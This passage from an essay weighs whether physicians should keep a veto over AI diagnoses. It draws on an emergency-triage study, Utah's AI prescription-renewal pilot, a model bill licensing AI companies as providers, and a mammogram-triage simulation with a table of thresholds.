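The model's lead over the better physician was largest at triage, when the least information was available. It got 51 of the 76 patients right, and the physician got 42. By admission, the gap had narrowed to two patients.

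Neither the patients nor the researchers had prepared these records for an AI, so the complaint that AI succeeds only on cleaned-up cases is weaker here. But staff had already examined the patients and written down what they found. The two physicians were giving second opinions from text and couldn't see whether a patient looked ill. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, thought it too optimistic to say that the model had beaten doctors at "emergency room decisions". Brodeur and colleagues similarly point out that emergency doctors mostly decide who is urgent, what to do immediately and where the patient should go.

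A good list of diagnoses can also lead to bad care. Brodeur told Fortune (2026) that AI tends to suggest unnecessary tests, which can do more harm than good. On a separate set of teaching cases, the model wasn't significantly better than physicians at listing the diagnoses a doctor must not miss.

The study is good evidence that a model can diagnose from notes better than capable physicians. Newer models have replaced o1, and Brodeur and colleagues expect them to do at least as well. However, the emergency experiment had no group of physicians who could override the model, so it doesn't show whether overrides would have improved or worsened the diagnoses.

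### Which replies would survive a better AI?

Some replies to the *JAMA* article are about the evidence so far. Others would still hold if AI did better on every measured outcome, including patients' survival and satisfaction.

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji replies that decades of attempts to improve hospitals have taught doctors that better scores on measurable steps don't necessarily mean better care. His example is the randomised trial of AI Consult in Kenya, where the tool improved clinicians' documentation but not the rate of treatment failure. His warning is sound, but the example is ambiguous because the clinicians often ignored good advice from the tool, and Emanuel could blame the humans in the loop for failing to use it. Ranji asks for trials that compare outcomes, and his objection would largely be met if AI alone had the best outcomes in those trials.

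The AMA's framework, *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), says that patients will continue to rely on physicians for the "synthesis, discernment, and accountability that technology alone cannot" provide. These reasons differ in strength. Synthesis and discernment are skills, and researchers can test whether an AI has them. If an AI were better at everything measured, those two reasons would no longer hold.

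The framework also calls for physicians to preserve trust through human connection. That could remain valuable however accurate AI becomes, which is a reason to have a doctor present, but it doesn't justify letting her change the diagnosis. Wachter compares physicians to hotel doormen, who do more than open the door, as a hotel discovers too late when it replaces them with an automatic one. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anybody, whereas American doctors make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year. That is a good objection to letting doctors overrule the AI, but a weak one to having them comfort and advise patients while the software makes the diagnosis.

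A third part of the framework would also still apply. It calls for the profession to preserve expertise that doesn't depend on AI, and Emanuel agrees that hospitals need doctors who can work through a power cut or a cyberattack. But given the evidence on fading skills, a doctor probably won't stay ready by signing off on the software's answers. She would need regular practice at deciding cases herself, which a hospital could arrange without giving her a veto over other cases.

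The argument that depends least on accuracy comes from an October commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine* by Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some kinds of diagnosis. But they argue that choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should run, and there is often no single correct answer. Patients differ from the people in clinical trials, and they want different things. Parsons and Rodman write that departing from the textbook answer is often good medicine, "and someone must answer for that deviation."

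Rodman is also one of the senior authors of the Boston study, so he is unlikely to underrate the technology. Still, the argument combines several separate points. The patient bears the risks, so the final say over them belongs to her, however good the AI is. That doesn't give her doctor the final say, and an AI might even be better than the doctor at finding out what she wants.

Parsons and Rodman also say that a clinician who will answer for the result weighs options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". This is a claim about behaviour, and it would fail if patients were happier with the system's choices than with the clinician's. Someone would still need to answer for the decision, but as argued earlier, in many cases that person could be whoever chose the system and its threshold.

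They hold that a clinician really owns a decision only if she still reasons about it. But if an AI became so reliable that a sensible doctor nearly always deferred to it, her reasoning would rarely affect the decision, and by this standard her ownership would be mostly a formality. Their argument is therefore most convincing for choices that depend on a patient's goals and least convincing for reading a scan.

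The *JAMA* argument assumes that the AI outperforms the expert, which is often untrue outside medicine. In the Dane County trial, following the risk score automatically would have produced worse bail decisions than the judge made.

### Utah's prescription pilot

An organisation can let AI act alone on a narrow task and refer the exceptions to a human, which is a middle option between a human veto on every case and no human at all. Utah began testing this for prescription renewals in January 2026, in a pilot with Doctronic, whose AI checks whether a patient can safely continue a drug. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes a list of 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled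 substances. Utah waived its own rules to allow this, and the FDA has signalled that it won't intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

The AI has not yet been allowed to act alone. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians were to review its output for the first 250 patients, and that the pilot was still in that phase in August. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports that when the state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot to be suspended, the state's AI office replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation.

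In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of its recommendations. At those rates, the AI would recommend 720 renewals per 1,000 requests, and physicians would reject about 65 that would have gone through if the AI had acted alone.

The agreement rate doesn't show how many of the 65 rejections were right. If most were, the AI isn't ready, but if most were overcautious, the reviewers are delaying drugs that patients need, as Emanuel would predict. An independent panel could settle this by examining the disputed cases and a sample of the agreed ones, since a doctor and an AI can both overlook the same drug interaction. So far the pilot's sample is small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has begun an independent review. At launch the company said that its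 system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time, according to Deseret News (2026). The 91% is for renewals, so the two figures don't contradict each other, but the 99% would have been a poor guide to the pilot.

Prescription renewals suit this arrangement in some ways. A doctor has already chosen the drug, the rules are fairly explicit, and a patient who can't get an appointment may run out of pills. But the Stanford scholar Michelle Mello points out that patients who skip the appointment miss a chance for preventive care. She also notes that Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for harm, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. If the company keeps that clause once doctors stop reviewing renewals, a harmed patient could find that nobody accepts responsibility.

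A model bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Joe Lonsdale of Palantir, takes a different approach to that problem. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) explains that states would license the company itself as a health care provider, with a provider–patient relationship to the people its AI treats. The company would keep its licence after two years only if the AI performed at least as well as a "reasonably prudent" human provider. This gives patients someone identifiable to hold accountable, but a serious weakness is that the company automatically gets a provisional licence on its own sworn statement if the state doesn't decide on its application within 90 days.

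The AMA opposes AI providers, but its existing policy on liability is close to the bill's. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026) reproduces that policy alongside a proposal to stop AI from replacing physicians as prescribers. Under the policy, developers of autonomous clinical AI must accept liability for its failures and misdiagnoses. A physician able to override the AI should also be in the loop "with few exceptions", which leaves some room for a task like renewals.

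### Clearing mammograms without a reader

Screening programmes could similarly let software clear the mammograms least likely to show cancer. The PRAIM simulation made this look promising, but the answer depends heavily on the software and the threshold. In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, researchers applied an open-source model called Mirai to 114,229 past mammograms from San Francisco. Radiologists had read all of them, so the researchers could work out what would have been lost if some had gone unread:

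| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms left unread | 36% | 75% |
| Cancers among them that radiologists had found | 30 | 141 |
| Healthy women among them whom radiologists had recalled | 2,444 | 5,803 |
| Readings per cancer found among them | about 1,370 | about 600 |

The researchers then assumed that radiologists with fewer images to read would find 30% of the cancers they had previously missed in the remaining images. At the lower threshold, radiologists would detect about 39 additional cancers, more than the 30 lost. At the higher threshold, they would detect only about 20, leaving 121 more missed cancers than before.

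The 30% figure is only an illustration, and nobody knows the real one. At the lower threshold, radiologists would have to find at least 23% of those missed cancers to make up the loss. At the higher threshold, even finding all 66 remaining missed cancers would not make up the loss.

The last row of the table allows a check without this assumption. European programmes pay for a second reading that finds roughly one extra cancer per 2,300 readings. If that is worth paying for, so is a first reading that finds one per 600, or even one per 1,370. But in PRAIM, radiologists found only one cancer in about 7,700 examinations tagged normal, so those readings would be much easier to give up. Leaving mammograms unread at either threshold would also have spared dozens of healthy women a recall for each cancer missed, and people will disagree about whether that is a good trade-off.

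### Separating the diagnosis from the treatment

Parsons and Rodman's argument suggests another division of labour, in which the AI makes the diagnosis and the patient and her doctor decide on treatment. Suppose an 82-year-old woman has a small, slow-growing cancer. The AI may be better than any doctor at identifying it and at estimating that surgery would give her, say, four more months on average. She should decide whether four months are worth the operation, and a doctor who knows her can help.

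The division is attractive because it gives the AI the part where researchers can most easily check its accuracy, but it doesn't separate what AI does well from what it does badly. In the five cases about what to do next, GPT-4 scored 42% and the newer model in Brodeur and colleagues' study scored 89% on a marking scheme that experts had agreed on. An AI that scores this well should probably be allowed to set out the treatment options, with the likely results of each.

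The danger is that the AI's suggestion settles the choice. Fortune describes a study in which 67% of physicians who had first recommended against a treatment reversed their recommendation after an AI suggested the opposite. Some may have been right to change their minds. But if the AI's advice doesn't account for what the patient wants, a doctor who defers to it no longer represents her. A clinic could reduce this risk by having the doctor record the patient's goals before either sees a recommendation.

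The doctor will also sometimes think the diagnosis itself is wrong. A hospital could let her order another test or ask a colleague to look, but not replace the diagnosis with her own. This would avoid many harmful overrides, because if she were mistaken, she would cause an extra test and some delay rather than replace a right answer with a wrong one. It would work badly in an emergency, and doctors who doubted too often would add to the unnecessary testing that Brodeur worries about. She would also need the authority to delay surgery or a dangerous drug until the result came back.
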